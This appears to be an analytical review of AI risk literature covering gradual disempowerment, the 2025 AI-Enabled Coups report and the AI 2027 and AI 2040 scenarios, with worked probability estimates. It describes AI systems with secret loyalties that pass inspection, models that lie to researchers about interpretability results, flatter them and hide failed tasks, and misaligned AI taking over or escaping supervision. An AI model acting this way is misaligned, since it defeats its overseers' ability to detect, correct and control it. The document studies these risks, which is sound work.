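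Christiano's version depends on a failure of training, so better training might prevent it. Critch's depends on competition but is mostly about industry. "Gradual Disempowerment" gives a more general reason to expect trouble, which is that institutions serve people because they need people. It applies that reason to companies, governments and culture, and explains why the usual remedies might all fail together. It also gave the danger a name that people could use in surveys and lists of priorities.

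The paper made an old worry clearer and better supported, but it reported no event or measurement that made the feared outcome more likely. Someone who had never thought the argument through could reasonably have raised their estimate after reading it. Specialists who had followed Christiano and Critch had less reason to, and many had already allowed for Christiano's scenario in the 2020 survey.

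### Whether aligned advisers would be enough

The most hopeful reply is that AI could solve the problem it causes. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) imagines everyone having a loyal AI representative as capable as anybody else's. It would invest its owner's savings as skilfully as a corporation invests its own, so she would keep her share of a growing economy. It would also warn her if shareholders were losing control of a company she had invested in, or voters of her government. Greenblatt thinks this would resolve most of the concern if it happened before people had lost their power. To help bring it about, he proposes requiring AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models to serve individual users. He wrote the essay in about an hour and a half and calls its proposals quick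 guesses, but the central idea is serious. Christiano had made a similar argument in reply to Critch, that AI managers who really served their shareholders would see a disaster coming and coordinate to prevent it.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, agrees that giving each person an AI representative would help, and his earlier paper recommended something similar. But states and corporations would also have AI, and could afford more of it. Someone who sues a large company today has a chance partly because even the cleverest person on the company's side is only human. If she relies on a cheap model while the company pays to run the best one at full power, he expects her to lose. The company's systems would also share a single aim, while millions of personal representatives would serve people who want different things. Kulveit concludes that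 people also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

He admits he doesn't know how a gap in capability affects what two AI systems can negotiate. His research group tried to study this by having AI systems bargain with one another, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. Until someone does those experiments, neither side can say how much better a company's AI would have to be before a personal representative stopped being useful.

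A commenter on Greenblatt's essay argued that while AI still needs skilled direction, representatives will be most useful to the lawyers and officials who are already good at getting their way. By the time AI no longer needs that direction, the commenter argued, most people will have lost their economic value and much of their influence. The commenter also asked what a representative could do for a labourer who had lost their job to robots and had nothing to bargain with.

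The labourer is a difficult case for Greenblatt because good investment can preserve a share of the world's wealth, but someone whose only asset was her ability to work has no share to preserve. Her representative could still tell her how to vote, but she would then be relying on democracy rather than on the advice. Representatives seem to help people keep power they already have but do little to replace power they have lost.

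### Oligarchy or the end of human control

Critics of the paper think it predicts the wrong catastrophe, because people who own a lot of capital would be in a much better position than labourers. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems did earn wages, they are cheap to copy, so competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax those wages at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. Humans as a whole could keep control of the economy, although a small number of them would have nearly all of it.

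Davidson says much the same about governments. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose their power if developers had solved alignment. They would want truthful AI advice and could get it. Because there are only a few dozen of them and they would deal with each other repeatedly, they should be able to agree on limits to competition before it ruined them all. He expects extreme power concentration, through economic drift rather than a coup. He considers gradual disempowerment a useful way to think about power concentration and misalignment, but not an important risk in its own right. Greenblatt also doubts that all humans would lose power, but finds it quite plausible that a small group would end up with much of it.

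One reply is that owning something is not the same as controlling it. Many shareholders already have little idea what their companies do, and heads of government often serve the institutions they are supposed to direct. Elites have also failed to turn one kind of power into another. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Those others were human, however, so the example shows that today's owners could lose their position but is little evidence about whether machines would get it.

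Kulveit also objects that purely economic answers ignore where people's preferences come from. A billionaire might keep all his shares and have AI systems that follow his orders exactly, but after twenty years of absorbing a culture that AI systems produced, he may order things he would once have found senseless.

Davidson tried to make the best case for the paper himself, using a similar idea. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several political blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. The systems don't seek power, but they have aims of their own and pursue them when they can. People gradually decide this is fine. They adopt ideologies that justify it, prefer AI that plays down the long-term danger, and treat warnings as attacks on their status. More sensible people invest carefully and keep some control, but they are a shrinking minority. Davidson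 found this scenario more convincing than he had expected.

The scenario needs AI systems misaligned enough to waste resources on their own aims but not enough to seize control. Davidson doubts that this partial misalignment would last. Companies would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, and reasonably trustworthy systems would help make their successors more trustworthy. If the systems secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary misaligned takeover. He allows that companies might be able to build truthful systems but choose not to because customers preferred flattery. That seems the most plausible way for partial misalignment to persist, since research wouldn't remove a commercial obstacle.

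Writers on the intelligence curse fall somewhere between the two sides. In a reply to Greenblatt, Laine said it was plausible that all humans would be disempowered, and more plausible that the vast majority would be. He distinguished the two theories by saying that the intelligence curse concerns economic and political incentives, whereas gradual disempowerment includes subtler changes in culture. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of the series, has a note that readers should not take inequality between people as its main concern. The essay is also about humanity's collective position and whether societies will still be able to change.

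As the arguments stand, the route to oligarchy is much easier to follow than the route to everyone losing power. Oligarchy requires only that wages disappear and governments respond to the loss, and the paper explains both well. For everyone to lose power, the winners must also give it up, and the paper says little about how particular people would come to do so. A forecaster who accepts the economic half of the argument but doubts the rest should therefore assign most of the probability to extreme power concentration.

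### Why voters might act too late

Nearly everyone would lose under either outcome, and in a democracy nearly everyone can vote. Davidson thinks the slow pace is a reason for optimism. A decline that takes years gives people time to understand what is happening and respond, with help from AI, whereas a coup may be too late to stop by the time they recognise it. Everyone would also have a stronger reason to act as things got worse. He concludes that researchers can leave much of this problem until later.

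This assumes that people will still be able to act when the harm becomes obvious. In the invented country, citizens lose the power to strike while public revenue is rising and the schools are still open. Most of them may be better off than ever. If the government later neglects them, they will be trying to regain influence with fewer ways to apply pressure. They may also need other countries to act with them, since a government that restricts AI alone risks losing business and military strength to its rivals.

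Jedlička, writing in August 2026, gives the most developed case for expecting resistance. He thinks the paper treats technology as the driver of history and leaves too little room for people to object. All its feedback loops make disempowerment worse. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers think a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless might organise against it long before it could. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by the approach of very advanced AI rather than by its arrival.

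This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. Kulveit and colleagues argued that resistance would become harder as each system weakened the others, but they didn't show that this would happen faster than people could organise. Jedlička's examples don't show that the resisters would win. A government afraid of unrest also has an extra reason to automate its police and army. Early resistance could prevent gradual disempowerment, but if it came late and failed, a few people could be left in charge of a state that no longer needed anyone else.

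### The missing probability

Kulveit and colleagues give no probability of their own for gradual disempowerment. They quote Critch, who in 2024 put the probability of a danger of this kind at 50 per cent, but they don't adopt his figure. Unlike Carlsmith, they don't offer a set of premises with a probability for each, so a reader can't work out an estimate from the paper.

Other writers have drawn very different conclusions from the same argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, even if developers succeed in aligning AI with its users. He thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans after developers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration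 or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If each of those were exactly ten times as likely, and there were no other risks, gradual disempowerment would make up one part in 21, or about 5 per cent, of the total risk, whatever that total is. His guess came from rough notes after a couple of days with the paper. It excludes the version he finds most convincing, in which the economy gradually disempowers nearly everyone and leaves a few owners, because he counts that as power concentration.

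## The AI-enabled coups report of 2025

Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power to AI, but he thinks a few people could use it to take power from everyone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report the research institute Forethought published in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the quickest way this might happen. They argue that a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They think heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to do this.

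The report concerns AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. This AI would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and it would control robots able to replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest AI company could perform about 10^23 calculations a second by 2030, while estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies (10^23 divided by 10^17 or by 10^13). The estimate is rough, but even its low end would give someone plotting a coup a million tireless experts.

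### Why coups have needed so many people

Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers or other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups, very few of them in mature democracies. In a military coup, officers take power by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a leader already in office gradually removes the courts, legislators and officials who could stop him, as happened in Venezuela. Both kinds need a lot of cooperation, because even a dictator depends on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going, any of whom may refuse.

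A coup can succeed even if most soldiers oppose it. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson explains how, using a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to kill one another, so each tries to join whichever side will win. Suppose that in an army of 1,000, 900 soldiers prefer the government and 100 are plotting against it. If the 900 know that they agree, the plot fails. But if the plotters capture the radio station and announce that the generals support them, each loyal soldier may conclude that most of the others have already changed sides. Speaking up is dangerous, so all 900 stay quiet, and their silence seems to confirm the announcement. Plotters can get the same result by gathering the top commanders, telling them that everyone present has agreed, and waiting to see whether anyone objects.

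This explains how very small forces have overthrown governments. Davidson and colleagues give three examples: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 in Ghana in 1981. They date the Gabonese coup to 1963, but it took place in February 1964. The plotters had neutralised Gabon's army but could not stop French troops from restoring President Léon M'Ba within days. All three countries were young states with short constitutional traditions, so these cases are a poor guide to how many soldiers a coup would take in Washington or Paris.

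Coup plotters also have to govern after they take power. Davidson mentioned a military regime in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one, because discontent was widespread and the regime needed the rest of society to keep the country working. AI could remove the need for human cooperation both in seizing power and in governing. Robots could supply the force, and other AI systems could do the work of officials who resigned and workers who went on strike. The new ruler could later replace even the allies who had helped him.

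### AI workforces loyal to one leader

The report calls AI systems "singularly loyal" if they obey one person or a small group over the law or the institution they work for. This loyalty can be open. Armies already answer to a commander-in-chief, and Davidson thinks current US law might allow the government to program military robots simply to follow the president's orders.

Military robots could enable a coup even if nobody was planning one when they entered service. In one of the report's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival buys robots whose makers have trained them to obey both the law and the head of state. In the rush to deploy them, nobody settles which comes first. When the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey it.

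Military robots that always obey can carry out a coup, but a better rule is hard to write. People may not trust robots to decide for themselves which orders are legal, and the robots might misjudge a crisis because their commander had lied to them about it. Programming them to stay out of politics wouldn't be enough either. Davidson told Filan that a coup could succeed with 10 per cent of the systems if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A safe robot army would therefore have to defend the legal government, so it would need to recognise which side that was when both claimed to be the government.

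Loyal AI could also help a leader who doesn't use the army. Davidson considers mature democracies fairly secure against military coups but less so against executive ones, and cites Hungary as a recent example of a government removing checks on its power. A leader attempting this today needs an ideology or an excuse to keep human supporters together, but AI officials could carry out surveillance and censorship without either.

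### Secret loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its institution while letting someone outside the chain of command use it. Davidson and colleagues compare such a system to a human spy, but copies of it could work throughout a government at the same time. They worry most about the heads of the companies that develop AI. A secret loyalty could be introduced at one of these companies long before an army inspected the systems it bought. As AI systems took over building their successors, fewer people at the company would be able to notice.

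An AI system with a secret loyalty conceals a goal that someone deliberately gave it. This closely resembles what alignment researchers call scheming, in which a system conceals goals its makers never intended. A government inspector would have much the same task in both cases, since either system would behave well under examination.

Davidson and colleagues cite experiments with "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to hide their aims, as evidence that secret loyalties are more than speculation. This is fairly weak evidence that such loyalties could enable a coup. They describe the deception that researchers had demonstrated by 2025 as basic and easy to discover. They also distinguish a system that misbehaves in a few preselected situations from one that pursues another person's interests reliably and flexibly, which a plotter would need. They thought it would be very difficult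 in 2025 to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing.

Whether it becomes easier to give AI systems hidden loyalties depends on the inspectors as well as the plotters. Better AI should also help people find these loyalties, and researchers have begun to test methods for doing so. But a government could miss a loyalty that was detectable in principle if it used weaker AI than the company it was inspecting, or had only limited access to the company's systems.

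### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

Someone could also become dangerously powerful by having far better AI than everyone else, even before armies and ministries used much AI. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to fall. When they wrote, the cost of developing frontier AI was multiplying by about 2.5 each year, and a US congressional commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AI, which could put all the leading work under one authority.

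The most important reason is that AI may speed up AI research. The report cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after full automation of AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. In that case, a developer four months behind the leader would be about as far behind as GPT-2, the 2019 model that wrote mostly unreliable prose, was behind ChatGPT.

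Davidson and colleagues also found evidence against concentration. In a dataset of the costliest AI models, they counted four groups between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty afterwards. The cost of reaching any given level of performance was also falling threefold each year, so a group with a third of the leader's budget could match its current model about a year later. They considered these reasons weaker than the ones for concentration. That is reasonable if research accelerates as much as they fear, because a year's delay would then leave a developer far behind. If it doesn't, falling costs could keep several developers at similar levels.

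Access to powerful models may narrow inside companies too. In 2025, many employees could use them with few safety restrictions, and the public received restricted versions months later. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 but hadn't released it when the report appeared in April. As models become more dangerous, companies have good reasons to limit access even for staff, but a chief executive may be able to demand an exemption. Automation would also leave fewer employees who need the strongest systems for their work.

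With exclusive access to advanced AI, a plotter could hack the army's robots, secretly manufacture his own, or get advice on winning elections and weakening the courts. The three risk factors reinforce one another. In the report's main scenario, the fictional Dr Nathan Reeves takes charge of a single US government AI project in 2030. He replaces its researchers with AI that obeys only him, and he alone can use the project's best AI adviser. Eventually the army relies on systems secretly loyal to him, and he uses its robots to surround the White House.

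The report deliberately leaves out some other ways of gaining power. For example, a company might grow so much faster than the rest of the economy that it could legally buy most of the country's resources. This would be extreme power concentration without a coup, so even a perfect estimate of coup risk would omit part of the risk of extreme power concentration.

### The argument beside the one for misaligned takeover

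In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a LessWrong forum post introducing the report, Davidson argued that the cases for worrying about coups and about misaligned takeover are almost the same, and he reduced each to three premises.

| Premise | Misaligned takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| **Control (the premise that differs)** | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
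| Seizure | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

The last premise differs only in who benefits, which follows from the premise about control. The comparison helps check whether a forecaster is consistent. Someone who thinks AI-enabled coups are impossible because no AI could overcome a modern army should reject misaligned takeover for the same reason. Conversely, anyone who accepts Carlsmith's view that AI systems might disempower humanity also accepts that AI could be powerful enough to stage a coup.

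However, the premise about control leaves out the group's motives. A few people could control superhuman AI and never use it to seize power. The report makes no claim about how many would try, and suggests that the most plausible plotters would at first want much less than that. Motive is one of the main disputes about misaligned takeover, because nobody knows what a future AI system would want. Human motives are less uncertain. More than 200 successful coups show that some people will seize a state when they can, though they don't show how common such people are among those likely to control advanced AI.

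### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to train their systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and to let auditors check for secret loyalties. They also want companies to protect their systems against their own senior executives and share the strongest capabilities with several independent parties. They recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, make sure nobody commands enough of it to stage a coup, and avoid a single national AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. They claim measures like these could reduce the danger to "very low levels" if work on them starts early enough.

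The people most able to stage a coup are often the people who could remove the safeguards against one. Davidson and colleagues admit this, but argue that no leader could remove all the safeguards alone, and that a leader may not think of seizing power unless an easy opportunity arises. They also hope that powerful people who don't know who would win a struggle for power will prefer a system that prevents anyone from seizing it.

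A less hopeful commenter on Davidson's post argued that a cynical leader might respond to the threat by putting allies in charge of AI companies and acting against people he distrusted, which would closely resemble an executive coup. Rules about obeying the law have a similar weakness, because somebody must interpret unclear laws. The report warns that if AI systems always deferred to a committee, the committee could stage a coup.

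### How likely and how neglected

Davidson called the risk of AI-enabled coups "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". The report describes the likelihood of a coup in words such as "serious" and "significant". Its 40 per cent figure concerns the speed of AI progress after automation. Deriving the probability of a coup from that figure would also require estimating how likely someone is to attempt one and how likely the attempt is to succeed.

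Davidson was similarly cautious when he spoke to Filan, saying that AI makes executive coups "a fair bit more plausible". His rough notes on gradual disempowerment suggest that he considers power concentration about as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment. Power concentration is a wider category than coups, though, so this is only an upper limit on his estimate for coups.

A coup in one country is also not an existential catastrophe unless its effects are worldwide and permanent. Davidson and colleagues argue that the winner of a coup in the country leading AI development might be able to dominate other countries and use AI to preserve the regime indefinitely. A forecaster who gave such a coup a 10 per cent chance, world domination after it a 50 per cent chance, and permanence after that a 50 per cent chance would assign 2.5 per cent to existential catastrophe by this route. The 2.5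 per cent is the figure comparable with her estimate for misaligned takeover.

The claim about neglect is easier to support, because 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration. Davidson argued in a footnote to his post that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as a takeover by misaligned AI, its neglect would still make a strong case for working on it. If the two were also equally likely and equally preventable, and the benefit of adding a researcher were inversely proportional to the size of the field, an extra person would do as much good in a field of 40 preventing human takeovers as in a field of 400 preventing AI takeovers. Davidson also thought that the danger of coups might persuade people who don't believe in misalignment to slow AI development.

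### Whether a human takeover would be worse

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which Forethought labelled a rough research note, Davidson (2025) questioned the assumption, held by most people who worry about AI, that a human dictator would be better than a hostile machine. He pointed out that people fall well short of their own moral standards, while current AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than most humans. He therefore expected future AI systems to live up to human morality better than a randomly chosen person would. In Forethought's newsletter edition, he acknowledged that later systems might be less nice, because more of their training would reward economically valuable work and a smaller share would teach them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

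However, people and AI systems that seize power are presumably worse than average for their kind. According to the forum copy of the essay, this matters because there is much more uncertainty about the values of future AI than about those of humans.

An invented example shows how selection could reverse the comparison. Suppose that, on a moral scale from 0 to 100, nine in ten people score 50 and the tenth scores 30, while nine in ten possible AI systems score 70 and the tenth scores 0. The average AI system scores 63, and the average person scores 48. But if only the worst in each group would seize power, the comparison would be between a human dictator who scores 30 and an AI system that scores 0.

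The good behaviour of current models is also limited evidence, because companies have trained and tested them in conditions where they could not have taken over a country. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that several people had previously concluded that a human takeover would probably be better. The commenter also stressed the word "might" in the title.

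The disagreement is about how bad the two outcomes would be, so evidence about the likelihood of coups can't settle it. A forecaster who came to agree with Davidson about severity could devote more effort to preventing coups without changing any probability estimates.

### When preventing a coup could do harm

Davidson's footnote is harder to defend if a human takeover would be much less bad than a takeover by misaligned AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human takeover could end the competition that causes most of the danger from misaligned AI. In that commenter's view, if it were also only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, it might be the best thing that could happen, and people who prevented it would be doing harm. Another commenter added that, on these assumptions, anyone who puts the chance of a misaligned AI takeover above 10 per cent should welcome a slightly higher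 chance of a human one.

Two numbers make the argument easier to assess. The first, *h*, is the harm of a human takeover, on a scale where the harm of a misaligned takeover is 1. The second, *s*, is the share of the additional coups that would happen without safeguards that displace a misaligned takeover, with the rest displacing futures in which nobody takes over. On average, each additional coup causes *h* of harm and avoids *s*, so its net harm is *h* − *s*. Preventing it is worthwhile if *s* is smaller than *h* and counterproductive if *s* is larger.

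| Severity of a human takeover (*h*) | Benefit of preventing ten coups if *s* = 0.05 | If *s* = 0.1 | If *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 9 | 7 |

The unit in the table is the harm of one misaligned takeover. The objection hardly matters for someone who agrees with Davidson that human takeover might be just as bad. It is serious only for those who think a dictatorship would preserve most of the future's value, and for them the result depends on *s*.

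The commenter's 10 per cent threshold assumes that coups are equally likely to displace either kind of future, so that *s* equals the probability of a misaligned takeover. Finnveden called the objection a good point and agreed that a successful coup would probably leave less risk of misaligned takeover, but he disputed that coups are equally likely to displace either future. He argued that a plotter has to trust AI to seize power for him, and can't rely on other people to supervise it because most of them oppose the coup. This gives a misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. If the AI hands power to the plotter instead, that suggests alignment was already going well and a misaligned takeover was unlikely anyway.

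Suppose that 20 of 100 futures would end in misaligned takeover without a coup, and that plotters attempt coups in ten of the 100 at random. On average, two attempts would rely on AI that was going to take over anyway, and that AI would keep the power for itself. The other eight attempts would succeed but would all displace futures without any takeover, so *s* is 0 rather than 0.2. Finnveden's point about supervision makes coups look even worse. If the AI in one of those eight futures was misaligned but human supervisors were containing it, the attempt would free it. Preventing all ten attempts would then avert seven human takeovers and one misaligned takeover. Even with *h* at 0.1, the benefit would be 1.7, most of it from averting the misaligned takeover.

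This calculation assumes that the AI that would eventually take over already exists when the plotters act. The original objection is stronger if the danger comes later, from systems that competing developers would build in a hurry, because a coup carried out with obedient AI might stop those developers in time. Another participant in the discussion doubted this, because a coup in one country would leave the international race going. Finnveden replied that a country with AI capable of a coup might have a large enough lead to end that race too, but agreed that this would not hold if the race is close.

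The same participant also suggested that misaligned AI might let a human ruler stay in office for as long as he was useful. Finnveden said that if the AI was certain to win in the end, whether to call this a human or a misaligned takeover was partly a matter of definition. A forecaster who called it a human takeover would have a higher estimate for coups, even if she agreed with everyone else about what would happen. Her *h* would also be closer to 1, because the added futures would be as bad as a misaligned takeover.

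Davidson replied that his footnote assumed work against human takeover wouldn't affect the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI. He agreed that such effects matter and that people should be very cautious about safeguards that reduce one danger by increasing the other. But he didn't think safeguards would usually involve this tradeoff, and preferred to assess each one separately.

Audits do well in such an assessment because they can also avert misaligned takeovers, by finding dangerous goals that nobody intended. In the least favourable case in the table, with *h* at 0.1 and *s* at 0.3, preventing one coup does 0.2 of harm. If the audits that prevented it also averted half a misaligned takeover on average, the overall benefit would be 0.3. Finnveden gave a similar example, in which a government demands audits to protect itself from plotters and also gets better protection from misaligned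 AI.

The recommendation to avoid a single national AI project is harder to judge. Several developers can check one another, which makes a coup more difficult, but competition may also encourage them all to neglect safety. Someone who thinks a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover could therefore support audits and still reasonably oppose this recommendation.

### A coup needs AI that obeys

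Finnveden's reply depends on the fact that a plotter needs obedient AI, which is also a reason to doubt that the risk of coups can simply be added to older estimates of misaligned takeover. Davidson and colleagues maintain that AI-enabled coups are a danger whether or not alignment succeeds, since a plotter might not realise that his AI is misaligned. But they think such a coup might last only until the AI took power for itself. A forecaster who classifies futures by who ends up in control would count that outcome as misaligned takeover. A permanent human dictatorship maintained by advanced AI requires alignment to have largely worked, at least in the sense that the AI does what the dictator wants.

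Alignment could also mean giving AI good values of its own, and a system with good values would refuse to help a plotter. One LessWrong commenter therefore argued that companies never have to build a model that helps with everything its user asks. Another objected that people might be unable to correct such a system if its values turned out to be wrong, and that it might take over to enforce them. Obedience lets people correct an AI system's mistakes, but it also makes the system useful to a dictator. The report proposes that AI should follow the law, in an attempt to keep some of the benefits of both obedience and good values.

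Because of this dependence, good news about alignment can make a human dictatorship more likely. A forecaster might give alignment a 50 per cent chance of working. If it fails, she puts the chance of a misaligned takeover at 30 per cent, and if it works, she puts the chance of a permanent human takeover at 10 per cent, so her overall estimates are 15 per cent for misaligned takeover and 5 per cent for human takeover. She then becomes 80 per cent confident that alignment will work, without learning anything new about coups. Her estimate for misaligned takeover falls to 6 per cent and her estimate for human takeover rises to 8 per cent. Her total risk falls from 20 to 14 per cent, while the share of it that comes from human takeover rises from a quarter to over half.

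## The endings of AI 2027 and AI 2040

An intelligence explosion could leave machines in charge if alignment fails. If alignment succeeds, a few people could end up in charge instead, because anyone plotting to seize power with AI needs it to obey them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story with one ending of each kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that forecasts AI progress, and Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Millions of people read the story, including the US vice president, according to a July 2026 interview from 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That same month, Kokotajlo and a partly different group of co-authors published a sequel, *AI 2040*, about what governments should do instead.

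### The story up to the branch point

The AI 2027 team started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the result and started again many times before they had a version they found plausible.

AI 2027 follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 is helping it improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it could without AI. OpenBrain's safety researchers can't tell whether Agent-1 is honest or has only learned to be honest about things they can check. It often flatters them, and in a few rigged demonstrations it hides evidence that it failed a task. China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power and is roughly six months behind, so its government starts merging the country's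 AI research into one collective.

In 2027 OpenBrain automates programming and then AI research. AI 2027 gives each stage a multiplier for the speed of research: 4 for a superhuman programmer, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence. At a multiplier of 25, three months bring as much progress as six years of unaided human work. This is why a lead of a few months matters in the story, and why China steals OpenBrain's best model.

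Meanwhile, OpenBrain's systems develop long-term goals that nobody intended. Earlier models sometimes lied, but these plot to gain power and plan to align their successors to themselves instead of to people. Researchers then discover that the AI has been lying about the results of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. They suspect it lied because the finished research would have exposed it. The news leaks, and the public is furious.

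OpenBrain's leaders and senior defence officials now have to decide whether to continue at full speed or go back to a less capable model. The evidence of misalignment is frightening but not conclusive, and China is only a few months behind. Concentrated human power therefore affects the story before anyone has built a superintelligence, because a handful of people who would lose a great deal of power by slowing down are deciding whether to risk everyone's lives. The public knows little about the situation, since it sees only systems months out of date.

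### Extinction or rule by committee

In the race ending, OpenBrain continues the race. The AI does very well in tests, and the US government deploys it throughout the armed forces and the civil service. The AI cites competition with China to argue for even wider deployment, and it easily persuades people because they already wanted this. It helps the country build robots very quickly. Once there are enough robots, the AI releases a bioweapon that kills all humans, and then sets off to colonise space.

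In the slowdown ending, the US government merges the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers to help with alignment. The combined project switches to a design that reasons in readable text, so researchers can catch misaligned plans as they form. The more transparent systems help them make breakthroughs, and OpenBrain builds a superintelligence aligned to an oversight committee of company leaders and government officials. The superintelligence gives the committee extremely good advice on achieving the committee's goals, which are mostly good for the world. The committee releases the AI to the public, and a period of rapid growth and prosperity follows. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker, and it agrees to cooperate in return for resources in deep space.

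Power therefore ends up with a few people whom nobody can remove, and everyone else depends on their goodwill. Kokotajlo and colleagues recognized this danger. One lesson they drew from the scenario is that anyone with total control of superintelligence could seize total power. Loyal AI would then free the new rulers from having to listen to "the law, the public, or even their previous allies". *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, the same month as Davidson's report on coups, so it covered both dangers from the beginning.

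The slowdown ending is a success under the narrow definition of existential catastrophe, but under the wide definition it might be a catastrophe if the committee's power proved permanent and its members or their successors used it badly.

Descriptions of this ending have also changed. In 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues said they had written it to show "a more hopeful way things could end". Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) summed up the likely result of the path in AI 2027 as "oligarchy or extinction". 80,000 Hours likewise introduced the scenario as one that ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The story is the same, and its authors had warned about the committee from the start. But a reader who saw only the later summaries would think both endings were disasters, and could easily conclude that the authors had become more worried about dictatorship.

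An obvious criticism of the slowdown ending is that it needs improbable luck. The people in charge have to slow down against their own interests, and the American lead has to last long enough for the work. The new design has to reveal the misalignment, and the researchers have to solve alignment within months. Then the committee has to behave well, and China's AI has to accept a deal. If each of these six events independently had a 70 per cent chance, the chance of all six would be about 12 per cent.

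The race ending also needs a long chain of events, and its details are no more certain than those of the slowdown ending. But the conditions for a good slowdown can fail in different ways. If alignment doesn't work in time, the story probably becomes one of misaligned takeover. If alignment works but the committee behaves badly, the result is a dictatorship. One member might also push the others aside, as in Kastner's story of an AI company's chief executive who quietly takes over. That story falls between the two endings of *AI 2027*, because the AI does what someone wants but the public gets none of the benefits of a well-meaning committee.

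### Two endings without odds

The published summary of *AI 2027* gives no probability for either ending. The scenario's stated aim was predictive accuracy, but its introduction describes the story as "one of many possible futures". Kokotajlo also told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that it laid out a concrete possible future.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending of AI 2027 first, by following the story where they thought it led. They added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show something more hopeful. The presence of two endings therefore doesn't mean that they consider each one 50% likely.

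The probability of each ending also depends on the probability of the events before it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the world will roughly follow the story up to the branch point, and an 80 per cent chance that OpenBrain would then race. She gives the race ending 8 per cent and the slowdown ending 2 per cent. The other 90 per cent covers futures the scenario doesn't describe, such as a takeover in 2035 or a coup by a government that had built its own AI. Her total for misaligned takeover might be 40 per cent, with only a fifth of that from futures like *AI 2027*.

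### Five plans for an American president

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its six authors include Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt, who had proposed giving everyone a loyal AI representative. In the new story, a US president has to choose among five plans in 2029, when full automation of AI research is about to begin.

The D in Plan D stands for "default" or "do nothing". AI companies race through the intelligence explosion and put AI in charge of research, factories and weapons so that the US can beat China. Under Plan C, the US still races but uses a few months of its lead to work on safety. Under Plan B, it also sabotages China's AI projects to make its lead last longer. Plan A is a deal with China to slow down, in which each side can check that the other is complying. Plan S is to shut it all down, which here means that people can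 keep using existing AI systems but nobody may create new ones.

Most of the scenario describes Plan A, in which the US and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion and let AI improve at something closer to its past pace. By the mid-2030s AI matches the best human experts, and progress then stops while researchers work on alignment with the help of a huge number of these AIs. They build superintelligence only in 2040. In the meantime, the economy at one point doubles every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs.

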